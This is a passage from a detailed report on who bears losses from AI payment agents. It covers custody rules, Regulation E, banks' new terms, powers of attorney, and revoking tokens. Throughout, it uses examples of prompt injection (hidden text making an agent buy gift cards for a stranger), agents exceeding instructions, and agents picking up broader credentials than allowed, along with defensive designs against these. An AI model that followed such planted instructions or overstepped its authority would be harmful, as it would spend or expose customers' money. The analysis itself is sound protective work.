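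The argument is right about the power a shared login gives, but it is much weaker as a case for applying the advisers' rule unchanged. The problem is the password itself, and replacing it with a token that can't add payees would do more good than having an accountant inspect the account.

### Theft, bankruptcy and bad judgment

The main objection to using custody rules here is that they protect against a different danger. Proskauer's *Regulation of Custodial Practices Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940* traces the custody rule to 1962 and says its purpose is to protect client assets from an adviser's unlawful activities and financial trouble. An agent can buy the wrong thing even when nothing has been stolen and its operator is solvent.

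The safeguards would mostly miss such mistakes. If the household agent bought the $480 games console, the bank would have kept the money safe until the sale, and an accountant would find nothing missing. The customer might notice the purchase on a statement, but only weeks later if they relied on the quarterly one.

An arrangement that counts as custody can put less money at risk than one that doesn't. An agent with trading authority over $20,000 could lose most of it on options without its operator having custody. Giving an agent a $500 prepaid card might give its operator custody, but the agent could lose at most $500. The potential loss from an agent's bad decisions depends on the size of the balance and the kinds of transaction it can make.

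But with agents, a mistake can also be a theft. If an agent follows a hidden instruction to send money to a criminal, the agent has misjudged and the customer has been robbed. The thief can use whatever power the agent has. With a trading-only connection, the thief could make the agent buy worthless shares, and might profit by selling it those shares, but couldn't simply have the cash sent over. With a shared login, the thief might get all the cash. The power to take is therefore quite a good measure of what a hijacked agent could give away, though a poor measure of the harm an honest but careless one could do.

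Bankruptcy is still the risk that distinguishes pooled holdings, because customers then need the pool to be separate from the operator's own money. The SEC's 2026 proposal tries to protect crypto clients from this risk. According to Bureaucracy Times, each client would agree in writing to treat the crypto as a financial asset under the Uniform Commercial Code, which generally keeps it out of reach of the adviser's creditors. A pooled agent wallet would need similar protection, which the agent's spending limits don't provide.

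### Agents that acquire new powers during a task

The operator's power can also grow during a task, even if the agent starts with a narrow token. Suppose the customer asks the agent to find a better account for $20,000 of idle cash. If the customer names two of their own accounts in writing, and the agent can only move money between them, an adviser doing the same job wouldn't have custody. If the agent instead finds the best interest rate, opens an account at a new bank and chooses the password, the customer ends up with a shared login they may never have seen, after approving only a search for a savings account.

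Refunds can also leave an operator holding a customer's assets. A dot that claims the $300 price difference on a television might receive it as a gift-card code in a mailbox that the operator runs. Anyone with the code can spend it, so the operator now holds $300 that belongs to the customer. Under the custody rule, an adviser that receives a client's assets by accident avoids custody by returning them to the sender within three business days. Here, that would just give the shop its refund back. The SEC's staff lets advisers forward a few kinds of payment, such as tax refunds, to the client or custodian instead, if they do so within five business days and keep records. A rule for agents would need a similar exception.

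*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) studies the problem in computing. In one example, an agent may spend $20 to rent a single isolated computer that can only read data. The price is correct, the token is valid and the seller delivers, but the agent receives an administrator's credential that can also reach outside networks. The purchase passes every check because none of them covers what the purchased resource can do.

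Budgets don't catch every case either. An agent with permission to run one helper might sign up under four names and get four helpers for free. Or it might get a refund for a purchase but keep a working credential, which restores the balance without removing the agent's power.

Zhu and Wang's remedy is to separate getting something from being able to use it:

1. The agent proposes what it wants to acquire.
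2. The system reserves the money or other allowance.
3. It sends the order.
4. Whatever comes back goes into quarantine, where the agent can't use it.
5. The system asks the provider what the new resource can actually do.
6. It activates the resource only if those powers, added to the ones the agent already has, stay within the task's limits.

The agent never sees the new credential. It gets a handle that works only through the checking system, which repeats its checks at each use. The sixth step also catches bad combinations of powers. For example, the customer might allow an agent to read private files or to publish on the web, but not both. If the agent already had one of these powers, the system would refuse it the other, even though that power would be harmless alone.

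In tests, the design accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a further trial with Docker, which runs programs in isolation, none of 16 unsafe requests started a program without authorization. Zhu and Wang chose these cases themselves, so the results are better evidence that the rules work as written than that they cover the situations agents will face in real use.

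The design also needs a lot of cooperation, because every acquisition has to go through the checking system and the provider has to supply reliable evidence of what it has delivered. A savings bank that shows a new password in the agent's browser meets neither requirement. For households, a cruder rule may work better for now, under which the agent can't open accounts and any refund goes back to the card used for the payment.

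### What would settle the question

The SEC could settle part of this with one more staff answer. It would address whether an adviser has custody if its software can stay signed in to a client's account but the adviser's own rules block withdrawals, and whether a code sent to the client's phone changes the result. It seems sensible to count a block only if someone other than the adviser enforces it, and to count the code as long as the software can't read it.

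An adviser could also ask for a no-action letter, in which SEC staff agree not to recommend enforcement if a firm meets certain conditions. Staff used one in 2025 to let state-chartered trust companies serve as qualified custodians for crypto, as Akin Gump's *SEC Allows State-Chartered Trust Companies to Serve as Crypto Custodians* explains. Or the SEC could state in the final version of its October proposal whether a software agent's approval can ever replace approval by one of the two people who must authorize a crypto transaction.

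None of this would decide the grocery case, because the SEC doesn't regulate checking accounts. State money-transmission regulators would have to decide whether a company that can send a customer's money, but never receives it, needs a license. If they required one, operators that store bank passwords would have a strong reason to ask banks for tokens that can't make transfers.

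## Who bears the loss when an agent goes wrong

Whether or not an operator has custody, somebody has to pay when the household agent loses money. It could happen in four ways:

- The agent makes a permitted but bad purchase, such as $90 of groceries that another shop sells for $60.
- It exceeds its instructions, for example by buying the $480 games console.
- An attacker manipulates it, perhaps with hidden text telling it to buy $400 of gift cards and email the codes to a stranger.
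- A thief steals its credential and spends the money without involving the agent.

Unless the shop gives a refund, the customer pays for the overpriced groceries under all four arrangements, just as if they had chosen the shop themselves. The other three events are harder to settle because the main US rule on bank payments depends on who gave whom a password, and it was written with relatives and thieves in mind.

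### Why the software doesn't pay

A court can order only a legal person to pay, which means a human being or an organization such as a company, and an AI agent is neither. After Air Canada's website chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about bereavement fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this suggestion and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

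American law reaches a similar result through the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, adopted by every state except New York, which has its own statute. The act covers programs that operate without a person reviewing each step, and it attributes what they do to the person using them. Two such programs can make a binding contract even if no human knew about it. The federal E-Sign Act also recognizes these contracts if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

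The drafters, writing in 1999, thought of a program as a tool that stays within its programming. They added in their comments that courts might have to reconsider if programs learned to act autonomously, and an agent that buys a console nobody asked for is arguably such a program. Until a court reconsiders, a shop that sold the console in good faith can probably hold the customer to the sale.

The customer could then try to recover the money from the operator, but the contract may not allow much. OpenAI's standard terms in 2025 capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months, which is $240 for someone paying $20 a month. Suing outside the contract is difficult too, because most states don't let people recover purely financial losses from a product's maker that way.

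Making the agent a legal person wouldn't solve this unless the agent also had money. The A-corp that Arbel and colleagues propose could be sued, but if it held $500 and owed a shop $5,000, the shop would normally lose $4,500.

### What Regulation E covers

Regulation E implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. It covers debit-card purchases, cash withdrawals and most online payments from consumers' bank accounts. It doesn't cover business accounts or most purchases and sales of securities, so a Robinhood customer can't use it to undo a bad trade.

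Under the regulation, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. If the games console arrives at the customer's house, the customer has benefited and should probably try to return it instead of disputing the payment. Only the stranger benefits from the gift cards, so that purchase meets the no-benefit condition.

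There is a large exception. A transfer does not count as unauthorized if the person who made it got the "access device" from the consumer, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person was no longer authorized. An access device can be a card, a password or any other means of access to the account. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation applies the exception to a relative or co-worker who does more than the consumer allowed. If the consumer lends a nephew a debit card to buy milk and he buys himself a bicycle, the consumer bears the whole loss.

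The exception does not apply when someone obtained the card or password through robbery or fraud. In 2021 the bureau confirmed that this covers a caller who pretends to be from the bank and talks a customer into revealing a login. Carelessness, such as writing a PIN on the card, doesn't increase what the customer owes.

When a thief has the card or password, the customer's share of the loss depends on how quickly they report it:

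| When the customer tells the bank | The most the customer can owe |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the theft | $50 |
| After two business days | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorized transfer | The amount above, plus every unauthorized transfer between day 60 and the report |

Suppose a bank sends a statement that shows a theft, and a week later a thief starts taking $500 every seven days. If the customer reports the thefts 80 days after the statement was sent, three of the $500 transfers will have happened after day 60. The customer could owe $1,500 for those three and up to $500 for the earlier ones. To hold the customer liable for the $1,500, the bank has to show that an earlier report would have prevented those three transfers.

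The bank also has the burden of proving that a disputed transfer was authorized. It normally has ten business days to investigate, but it can take 45 days, or 90 for a debit-card purchase, if it puts the money back in the account in the meantime.

The 1978 act forbids any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it, though a bank's contract may offer more protection than the act requires.

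### Whether an agent is more like a nephew or a virus

The exception for borrowed passwords applies only to a "person", which includes a company but not software. But a bank could argue that a customer who signs a dot in to their account has given the login to OpenAI. OpenAI would be in the nephew's position, and the customer would be liable for everything the dot did, up to the full $20,000, until the customer told the bank to stop accepting the dot's transfers.

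The bank could also argue that the agent is only the customer's tool, as the electronic-transactions laws suggest, so the customer initiated every payment and none was unauthorized. This argument is weaker when an attacker is involved. If a virus on the customer's laptop sends money to a criminal, the criminal has made the transfer, even though it came from the customer's machine.

Who pays for the gift cards depends on which comparison fits the hijacked agent. If it is like an employee who has the boss's password and falls for a fake invoice, the customer pays. If it is like a laptop with a virus, the bank pays everything above the customer's small share. When an operator stores a shared login, the employee comparison seems closer to the text of the rule, since the customer did give a company the login. A customer whose agent runs entirely on their own laptop has a better claim, because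 they didn't give the password to anyone.

Scoped tokens would make some of these disputes easier to resolve. An access device has to be something the consumer can use, and a token that works only for the agent may not qualify. If it doesn't, the exception wouldn't apply, and the bank would have to show that the agent had actual authority. A token is also good evidence of what the customer allowed. If the bank lets through a $600 payment on a token limited to $500, it has made an error and should have to correct it. The token helps less with the gift cards, because they fit within its terms. The customer would have to prove what they told the agent, and the operator holds the records of those instructions.

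### Credit cards, wires and stablecoins

Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized use to $50, even if the cardholder is slow to report it. But the limit doesn't apply if the person using the card had apparent authority, meaning that an outsider would reasonably have thought the use was permitted.

A federal appeals court applied that test in *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991). Towers had given a fuel card to a pilot who worked for the company managing its jet. He charged about $89,000 of fuel for flights that Towers hadn't agreed to pay for. The court held Towers liable because sellers who saw him with the card had reason to think he was allowed to use it. A grocer has much the same reason to think an AI agent is allowed to use a card its user gave it.

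Credit cards are more useful than debit cards when the shop is at fault. A credit cardholder can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or weren't what the shop agreed to supply. Regulation E gives no similar right for debit cards, although the card networks' own rules may. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), which covered a November banking conference, noted that the two kinds of card give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. A ChatGPT Wallet user who wants the stronger rights would do better to register a credit card, although neither kind helps much if the shop delivers exactly what the agent ordered.

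Wire transfers are riskier for the customer. Regulation E excludes transfers over the main wire networks, and state commercial law often lets a bank treat a wire as authorized if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure. Under Citi's wire transfer terms, a request made with the customer's login and any codes the bank asks for counts as authorized, whoever sent it. *Attorney General James Sues Citibank for Failing to Protect and Reimburse Victims* (Dissent, 2024) covers New York's challenge to Citi's treatment of fraud victims. The state argued that the 1978 act covers one part of an online wire, the customer's payment to their own bank. A federal judge let that claim go ahead in January 2025.

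With stablecoins, there may be no institution to ask for a refund. Once the network accepts a payment from a wallet whose key the customer controls, nobody can charge it back. The law is less clear when a company holds the coins in an account for the customer. A federal judge in New York held in 2023 that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 can cover cryptocurrency. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to take a similar view in January 2025 but withdrew the proposal that May. A customer with $500 in an agent wallet should assume that all of it could be stolen and never recovered.

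### The terms banks adopted in November

The October blocks kept some agents out. In November, several banks also rewrote their contracts to put losses on customers whose agents got in anyway.

Citi (2026) added a section on third-party AI agents to its online agreement. The fullest account is a Korean news report, *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026). Citi defines an agent as software that acts for the user or on the user's instructions, whether or not it is autonomous. If a customer gives an agent their login, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorized. Citi accepts no duty to check that the agent is following its instructions, so the customer bears any loss if the agent misunderstands or exceeds them.

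If another person or agent gets hold of a customer's login, Citi also treats what they do with it as authorized by the customer, except where the law provides otherwise. That exception may turn out to be the most important part of the section.

PNC changed its terms on November 18, and Citizens emailed its customers the same week. According to 송, both banks disclaim responsibility for what a third-party agent does once a customer has given it access. Citizens warned customers that they would be responsible for everything an AI assistant did.

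Wells Fargo may treat an agent's requests as if they came directly from the customer, according to the bank's summary of terms that took effect on November 24, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026). In the Swedish news report *Bankerna*, Colliander (2026) describes the agreement itself as stricter. The bank doesn't have to check an agent's authority, and the customer is responsible even for actions that exceed it. The customer must also withdraw the agent's access in time, keep proof of having done so, and show it to the bank on request.

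A spokesperson explained that customers can cancel an agent's permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't always see it. That is a fair reason for requiring customers to tell the bank, but a weaker one for requiring proof, because Regulation E only requires them to notify the bank. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if the customer can prove they told the agent to stop and it carries on anyway. Under the regulation, the bank should bear the loss from later transfers if the customer had also told the bank.

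Much of this language is older than AI agents. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026) makes customers responsible for transactions by people they have appointed to use their accounts, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibits it. That is reasonable for a relative whom the customer chose and the bank enrolled under a separate username, but less reasonable for software that a stranger can redirect with a line of hidden text.

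Citi doesn't apply its new section to its own AI agents. A decent argument for this exemption is that Citi can test and repair its own software but not Muse. But the exemption also makes a rival's agent riskier to use than the bank's, at a time when banks fear that outside agents will move deposits elsewhere. By contrast, if a customer lets someone else into their account, Wells Fargo holds the customer responsible for what that person does through the bank's own AI tools.

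### When a thief robs the operator

The strongest challenge to these terms would come from a theft in which neither the customer nor the agent was at fault. Suppose a criminal breaks into an operator's servers, copies the customer's bank login and uses it to transfer $5,000. The customer finds out on Monday and calls the bank on Tuesday.

Under Regulation E, the customer should owe no more than $50. The exception covers only the person who received the login from the customer, and the customer gave it to the operator, not to the criminal. Carelessness doesn't increase the customer's share of the loss, even if sharing the password was unwise. If a burglar had stolen the password from the customer's notebook, the bank would have had to refund the other $4,950.

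Citi could reply that its terms waive no right, because they only record that the customer authorized whoever ended up with the login, and the 1978 act never protected authorized transfers. According to 송, the news site Startup Fortune noticed the same effect and thought it excessive for a contract to treat the use of a stolen password as the customer's own instruction. A court would probably reject Citi's argument, because it would let a bank avoid the act entirely by having customers agree in advance that any thief is authorized. Actual authority also normally requires the customer to have shown someone that they may act, and the customer has not done this for a thief.

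Citi's exception for applicable law may lead to the same result without a court striking out any terms. The terms could still discourage claims, since a customer who reads that they are liable for hacking may never ask for the $4,950. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned that putting unenforceable terms in a consumer contract can be deceptive. It withdrew that guidance in 2025.

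The terms are on firmer ground when the agent exceeds its instructions, because there they mostly repeat the official interpretation about relatives and co-workers.

On December 7, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) relayed a report that regulators were examining whether the banks' liability policies for agents are unfair. Those policies continue to apply unless an agency or court acts against them.

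### Who would pay in the household case

The table covers customers whose money is in an American bank account, whose payments come under Regulation E, and who report a problem within two business days. The funded account is either a prepaid card registered in the customer's name or a stablecoin wallet.

| Event | Shared login | Scoped token | Funded account | Pooled holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
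| Permitted but bad purchase | Customer | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Agent exceeds its instructions | **Unsettled.** Probably the customer, up to $20,000 | **Unsettled.** Probably the customer up to $500 a week, and the bank for anything over the limit | Card: **unsettled**, probably the customer, up to $500. Wallet: customer, up to $500 | **Unsettled.** Operator or customer, depending largely on their contract |
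| Attacker manipulates the agent | **Unsettled.** Customer, up to $20,000, or the bank above $50 | **Unsettled.** Customer, up to $500 a week, or the bank above $50 | Card: **unsettled**, customer or issuer. Wallet: customer, up to $500 | **Unsettled.** Operator or customer |
| Thief steals the credential | **Unsettled** under the new terms. Probably the bank above $50 | Probably the bank above $50 | Card: issuer above $50. Wallet: customer, up to $500 | Operator, if it can pay |

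Registering the prepaid card matters because an issuer can refuse these protections if it hasn't verified who the customer is. The wallet entries cover cases where the wallet company's service worked properly. If its signing service ignored the customer's limit, the customer might have a claim against the company.

The pooled holding is hard to classify because the operator may have taken the bank's place. A company that holds dollar balances for consumers to spend at many shops is usually subject to Regulation E, so it would owe refunds for thefts from those balances. The customer's own bank would have little responsibility, because it sent $500 to the operator as the customer asked. If thieves emptied the operator's whole $50 million pool, customers could collect refunds only from whatever money the operator had left.

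The unsettled entries matter much more for a shared login than for a funded account. The customer with a shared login could lose $20,000 if a court sided with the bank. The customer with a $500 card faces the same legal question but could lose only $500, so might reasonably decide not to pursue an answer.

### Proposals for who should pay

A long-standing idea in the economics of law is to put each loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. The bank can most easily enforce a $500 limit, so it would cover any payment that exceeded the limit. The operator would pay when hidden text misdirected its model or a thief copied its stored passwords. The customer would still pay for overpriced groceries, because they chose the agent and the budget.

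It is often hard to decide who should bear a loss because several parties could have prevented it. When an agent sends gift-card codes to a stranger, the operator could have trained the model better, the supermarket could have held the order, and the bank could have noticed an odd payment. In Digital Transactions (2026), a fraud-software executive complained that the banks his company works with can't reliably tell a customer from an agent acting for that customer. Deciding who was most at fault could leave a household without $5,000 for months.

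Some evidence suggests that making banks pay for fraud improves security. Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore compared disputes over cash machines in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006). American banks had to prove that a disputed withdrawal was genuine or refund it, while British banks could usually insist that the customer was wrong. The British banks spent more on security and still suffered more fraud, apparently because staff who expected complaints to be dismissed became careless. But a bank can't redesign an agent built by OpenAI or Meta the way it can redesign its own cash machines, and having to pay for those agents' mistakes gives it another reason to block them all.

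Others would make operators pay. At the November conference that PYMNTS covered, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. An operator can see both the instruction and what the agent did, and can fix the fault for every user at once. Customers can do much less. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University, points out in Colliander's report that they approve goals, not every click.

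Operators would object that users give vague instructions and sometimes lie about them. A user who regretted buying a console could claim never to have asked for it. To defend itself, the operator would need detailed records, which means storing more about its users' lives. Some agents are also free programs that people run on their own computers, with no company to pay for losses.

Under Regulation E, a company that has no agreement with a customer's bank but issues a card or code for getting into the account takes on many of the bank's responsibilities. An operator that uses the customer's own password seems to escape these responsibilities because it has issued nothing. The rule therefore treats the more dangerous practice more leniently. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could fix this by extending the responsibilities to companies that store bank passwords.

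European law holds operators liable without making the customer wait for a refund. If an unauthorized payment goes through a licensed payment company, the customer's bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The bank can then recover the money from the payment company if the company was responsible. To get a license, the company must have insurance or a similar guarantee. An American bank has no such claim against an operator it has never dealt with, so copying the European rule would also require licensing operators and having them identify themselves to banks.

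Insurance could also work without new law. American Express has introduced purchase protection for transactions that AI agents carry out, which Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce* presents as an answer to people's distrust of agents. It comes with controls over how much agents can spend and at which shops. Such controls make protection cheaper to provide because they limit how much an agent can lose. If one customer in 1,000 lost everything their agent could reach each year (an invented rate), covering a $500 allowance would cost 50 cents per customer. Covering a login to an account holding $20,000 would cost $20, or about 8 percent of a $240 annual subscription.

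Those averages assume that losses happen separately, as house fires mostly do. Agents from the same operator run on the same model, so a trick that works on one may work on all of them in an afternoon. If 100,000 customers each lost $500, the insurer would owe $50 million at once. If the agents had shared logins to accounts holding $20,000 each, it could owe $2 billion. An insurer would probably cap its total payout, exclude shared logins, or both. In 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related losses from their business policies.

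The European approach seems the most promising of these, because the customer gets the money back quickly while the companies argue about fault. It would work best with scoped tokens, because the bank would know which operator to bill. For now, an American customer can get some of the same protection by paying with a credit card and keeping the agent's limit low.

### The ruling that would fill most of the table

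The main open question is whether a transfer is unauthorized under Regulation E when a customer gave an agent access to the account and an attacker then manipulated the agent. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could answer by adding a paragraph to its official interpretation, next to the one about relatives and co-workers. It would have to decide whether giving an agent a login counts as giving it to the agent's operator, and whether a hijacked agent is more like an employee who has been tricked or a laptop infected with malware. A bank that followed the interpretation in good faith would be protected from liability under the 1978 act, so banks would have good reason to follow it. But since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

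A federal appeals court could also answer the question, but a suitable case may be slow to arrive. Wells Fargo's agreement sends most disputes to binding arbitration and bars class actions, and an arbitrator's decision applies only to the parties. A state attorney general isn't party to those agreements and could sue without waiting for a customer to do so, as New York's did over Citi's treatment of fraud victims. The clearest test would be a case in which a customer gave an agent a login, lost money to a hidden instruction and reported it within two days, and the bank refused to reimburse the loss, citing its November terms. If the customer won, the bank would owe everything above $50; otherwise, the customer's protection would depend on how tightly the agent's access had been limited.

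## Limiting and withdrawing an agent's authority

How much a customer can lose also depends on how quickly they can stop the agent. The law of powers of attorney has long had rules for limiting and revoking one person's power over another's money. Those rules don't bind an AI agent directly, but they address the same problem, which is that people who rely on someone's authority may not know it has ended.

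### General and limited powers

A general power of attorney lets the attorney-in-fact do almost anything with the owner's property that the owner could do. A limited one covers particular subjects or a single transaction, such as the sale of a car. The main American text is the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model law that NCCUSL, a national commission, drafted for the states to adopt. The Wyoming Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2017) is one state's version. The act leaves some questions to judge-made law, which the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out. Both the act and the Restatement use the word "agent" for the representative.

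Under the act, an owner can grant power over a whole subject just by naming it. "Banks and other financial institutions" covers more than the name suggests, including withdrawing money, opening accounts at a bank the attorney-in-fact chooses, and borrowing against the owner's belongings. If the customer with $20,000 initialed that line so that a niece could buy groceries, the niece could also take out a loan. To prevent this, the customer would have to write the $500 weekly limit into the document. Broad OAuth scopes carry a similar risk, because a short name can stand for a long list of permissions that few people read.

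Even under a general power of attorney, an attorney-in-fact needs express permission in the document to make gifts, change who will receive a life insurance payout, set up or revoke a trust, or pass the authority to someone else. NCCUSL singled out these acts because they can use up the owner's property or disrupt plans for inheritance.

Banks could copy this idea for agents. They could require separate approvals for adding a payee, changing a phone number and passing a token to another agent, even if the customer had already clicked "full access". The Model Context Protocol's fallback, by contrast, is to request every listed permission.

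### What an attorney-in-fact owes the owner

An attorney-in-fact must act in good faith, stay within the authority granted, and follow what they know of the owner's reasonable expectations. The owner can't waive these duties. Unless the document provides otherwise, the attorney-in-fact must also be loyal and careful, avoid conflicts of interest, and keep a record of every receipt, payment and transaction. An owner who asks for the records should get them within 30 days, or within 60 if the attorney-in-fact explains the delay in writing.

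The American Law Institute adds that a representative can't accept a benefit from a third party for doing business with it, unless the owner knows the relevant facts and agrees. The niece couldn't secretly take a 5 percent commission from the grocer. If the same rule applied to operators, they couldn't secretly take money from a shop for steering agents to it.

Representatives must also keep the owner's property separate from their own and account for it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) lists this duty among those that might guide software design. A funded account in the customer's name fulfills it almost automatically. When funds are pooled, the operator has to keep them separate and account for them through its bank accounts and ledger.

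### Why banks can rely on the document

A bank that accepts a notarized power of attorney in good faith can treat it as valid, even if the owner's signature was forged or the attorney-in-fact was exceeding the authority granted. The bank loses this protection only if it actually knew of the problem. The rule puts the risk on the owner because a power of attorney is useless if nobody will accept it. In a survey that NCCUSL cites, 63 percent of respondents reported occasional difficulty getting others to accept one, and 17 percent reported frequent difficulty.

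The act therefore also penalizes unjustified refusals. A bank has seven business days to accept the document or ask for a sworn certification, a translation or a lawyer's opinion. If it refuses without a good reason, a court can order it to accept the document and pay the other side's legal fees. Good reasons include an honest belief that the power is invalid, or a report to the authorities that the attorney-in-fact may be abusing the owner. States can choose a version that applies only to standard forms.

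A customer who wants a niece to pay the bills can therefore often make the bank deal with her, but the act gives the customer no such right for Muse.

### Authority that outlasts its withdrawal

Suppose the customer phones the niece on Monday and revokes her power of attorney. On Tuesday the niece takes the document to a branch that doesn't know about the revocation and withdraws $3,000. Her actual authority ended with the phone call, but the bank can still rely on the document, so the customer has to recover the money from the niece. If the customer had instead sent a letter that hadn't yet arrived, the niece would still have had actual authority, because a revocation takes effect only when the representative has notice of it.

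Only apparent authority remained on Tuesday. According to the American Law Institute, apparent authority ends only when an outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority. An English court applied this rule in *Drew v Nunn* (1879), holding a man liable for goods his wife had ordered after he became insane. His illness had ended her actual authority, but he had earlier presented her to the trader as authorized, and the trader didn't know about the illness. Without such a rule, a trader would have to check with the owner before every sale, and there would be little point in having a representative.

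Telling one part of a bank that an agent's authority has been revoked may not be enough. Under the act, a company doesn't count as knowing about a revocation if the employee who handles the transaction doesn't know. A customer who told the call center could still lose money through a transaction at a branch. Computer systems have much the same problem when one server cancels a token and another continues to accept it.

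A power of attorney doesn't expire just because it is old, and signing a new one doesn't cancel the old one unless the new document makes that clear. Permissions for AI agents usually work the same way, so a customer who switches from one shopping agent to another may leave both with access.

### Powers the owner can't revoke

An owner can normally revoke a representative's authority even after promising not to, although the owner might have to pay damages for breaking the promise. This would still be true if an operator wrote "irrevocable" into its terms.

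The exception is a power given as security. Suppose a customer borrows $10,000 and pledges shares, which the lender may sell if the customer stops paying. If the customer could revoke that power after missing a payment, the security would be worthless. The power protects the lender, so unless the two agree otherwise, it survives revocation and may survive the customer's death. It ends when the customer repays the loan. NCCUSL leaves such powers out of the act because the lender isn't meant to look after the borrower's interests.

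An agent could create a power over the customer's money that outlasts the agent's own access, without the customer thinking much about it. An operator might pay for $500 of groceries in advance and take a right to collect the money from the customer's bank account. Canceling the agent's shopping token would stop new orders, but the operator might still be able to collect the $500. Some blockchain lending programs sell a borrower's collateral automatically, and the borrower can prevent this only by repaying or adding collateral. An agent's permissions should therefore distinguish between spending the customer's money and borrowing against it.

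### Why software can't be an attorney-in-fact

An attorney-in-fact has to be a "person". NCCUSL's definition of the word includes companies and other legal entities but doesn't mention programs. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* points out that the Restatement's official comments also treat a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, although they limit this to programs "at present". Powell would recognize autonomous systems as persons for this purpose. Failing that, he would let them act through limited liability companies that they controlled, though he notes that a state could prevent this by amending its company law.

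Desai and Riedl object that the law relies on representatives agreeing to serve and wanting to avoid lawsuits, but software can't agree to anything and doesn't care about penalties the way a person does. A new definition wouldn't remove this objection. They would use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. In some respects they expect software to do better than a person, because a developer can build a system that has little room to withhold information from its user, whereas a niece can hide a bad purchase.

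A company can be an attorney-in-fact, so a customer could in principle appoint the operator. The operator would then owe the duties of loyalty and record-keeping for whatever its agent did. Operators are more likely to disclaim responsibility in their consumer terms than to accept those duties, and the bank probably still wouldn't have to let the operator sign in with the customer's password.

Most of the rules about limits and records work fairly well for AI agents, but the rules about when authority ends do not. A power of attorney ends when the owner dies or its purpose is complete. A token issued to buy groceries for a birthday party keeps working after the party, and even after the customer's death, until it expires or someone cancels it.

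If the customer falls ill, a spouse, child or caregiver can ask a court to review what an attorney-in-fact is doing, but they may not know that an AI agent has access to the customer's accounts. A customer who uses agents for anything important would be wise to name a human attorney-in-fact who knows which agents the customer uses and how to shut them off.

### Changing a password

Changing the password on a shared login may not end an agent's access. It prevents anyone from signing in with the old password, but some sites leave existing sessions open, so an agent with a sign-in cookie can keep using the account. The customer should also use the site's option to sign out everywhere, if it has one.

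An agent may be able to get back into an account after the customer changes the password. If the customer saves the new password in the password manager that the agent uses, the agent may receive it automatically. If the agent can read the customer's email, it might be able to reset the password itself. Asking the bank to freeze the account is more reliable, but a freeze also stops the customer's mortgage payment.

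### Canceling tokens

RFC 7009, a 2013 standard, covers token revocation in OAuth. The operator's software sends a token to the bank's authorization server, which cancels the token. Servers that follow the standard must be able to cancel refresh tokens, which agents use to get new access tokens. They should be able to cancel access tokens too, but don't have to. The request comes from the operator, so a customer who no longer trusts the operator needs a "disconnect" button at the bank, but the standard doesn't require banks to provide one.

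Canceling the refresh token doesn't always stop the agent immediately. Many access tokens are self-contained, so the payment service checks the bank's signature and the expiry time without contacting the authorization server to confirm that the token is still valid. If an agent gets a one-hour token at noon and the customer disconnects the agent at 12:05, the token works for another 55 minutes.

The simplest way to limit an agent's authority is to make its tokens expire sooner. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests a lifetime of about five minutes. An agent running around the clock would then need 288 tokens a day, and each renewal adds a short delay and could fail.

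Alternatively, the payment service can check a token with the authorization server every time the agent uses it (introspection), so the agent's next request after a revocation fails. This adds a short delay to each payment, which *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* describes as acceptable in most cases. The bank also has to decide whether the payment service should accept tokens when the authorization server is down. If it accepts them, revocations won't work during the outage, and if it refuses them, no agent can pay. Refusing seems clearly better for payments.

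Introspection is easy enough when one bank runs both services, but when several companies are involved, they can send each other warnings instead. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets a sign-in service notify other services, almost at once, that it has ended a user's session or an agent's access, though services that haven't joined won't get the warning.

South suggests limiting how many times an agent can use a credential, because a fast agent can do a lot of damage before even a short-lived token expires. An agent making ten payments a second could make 3,000 with a five-minute token, but only four if the token were also limited to four uses.

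### Removing a session key

A session key for a smart-contract account is harder to cancel quickly, because the rule that accepts it is on the blockchain. The customer has to send a transaction that removes the key, pay the network's fee, and wait for the network to process the transaction. That can take seconds or minutes, depending on the blockchain and how busy it is. A hijacked agent could submit another payment in that time, and might offer a higher fee to have it processed first.

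Alchemy's *Agent wallets* (2026) recommends adding a server that checks each request before anything reaches the blockchain. The customer can then end a session without a transaction, because the server refuses the next request. Alchemy sells wallets that work this way and was comparing them with its rivals' products, but the reasoning is sound. The paper acknowledges that a rule on the blockchain is harder for a compromised agent to get around, and suggests keeping one as a second defense. It gives no measured times for either method.

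The server protects the customer only if every payment has to pass through it. If a thief has copied a session key that the blockchain accepts directly, the customer still has to remove that key from the blockchain. An expiry date helps in either case, because the key eventually stops working even if nobody notices the theft.

### Stopping a chain of agents

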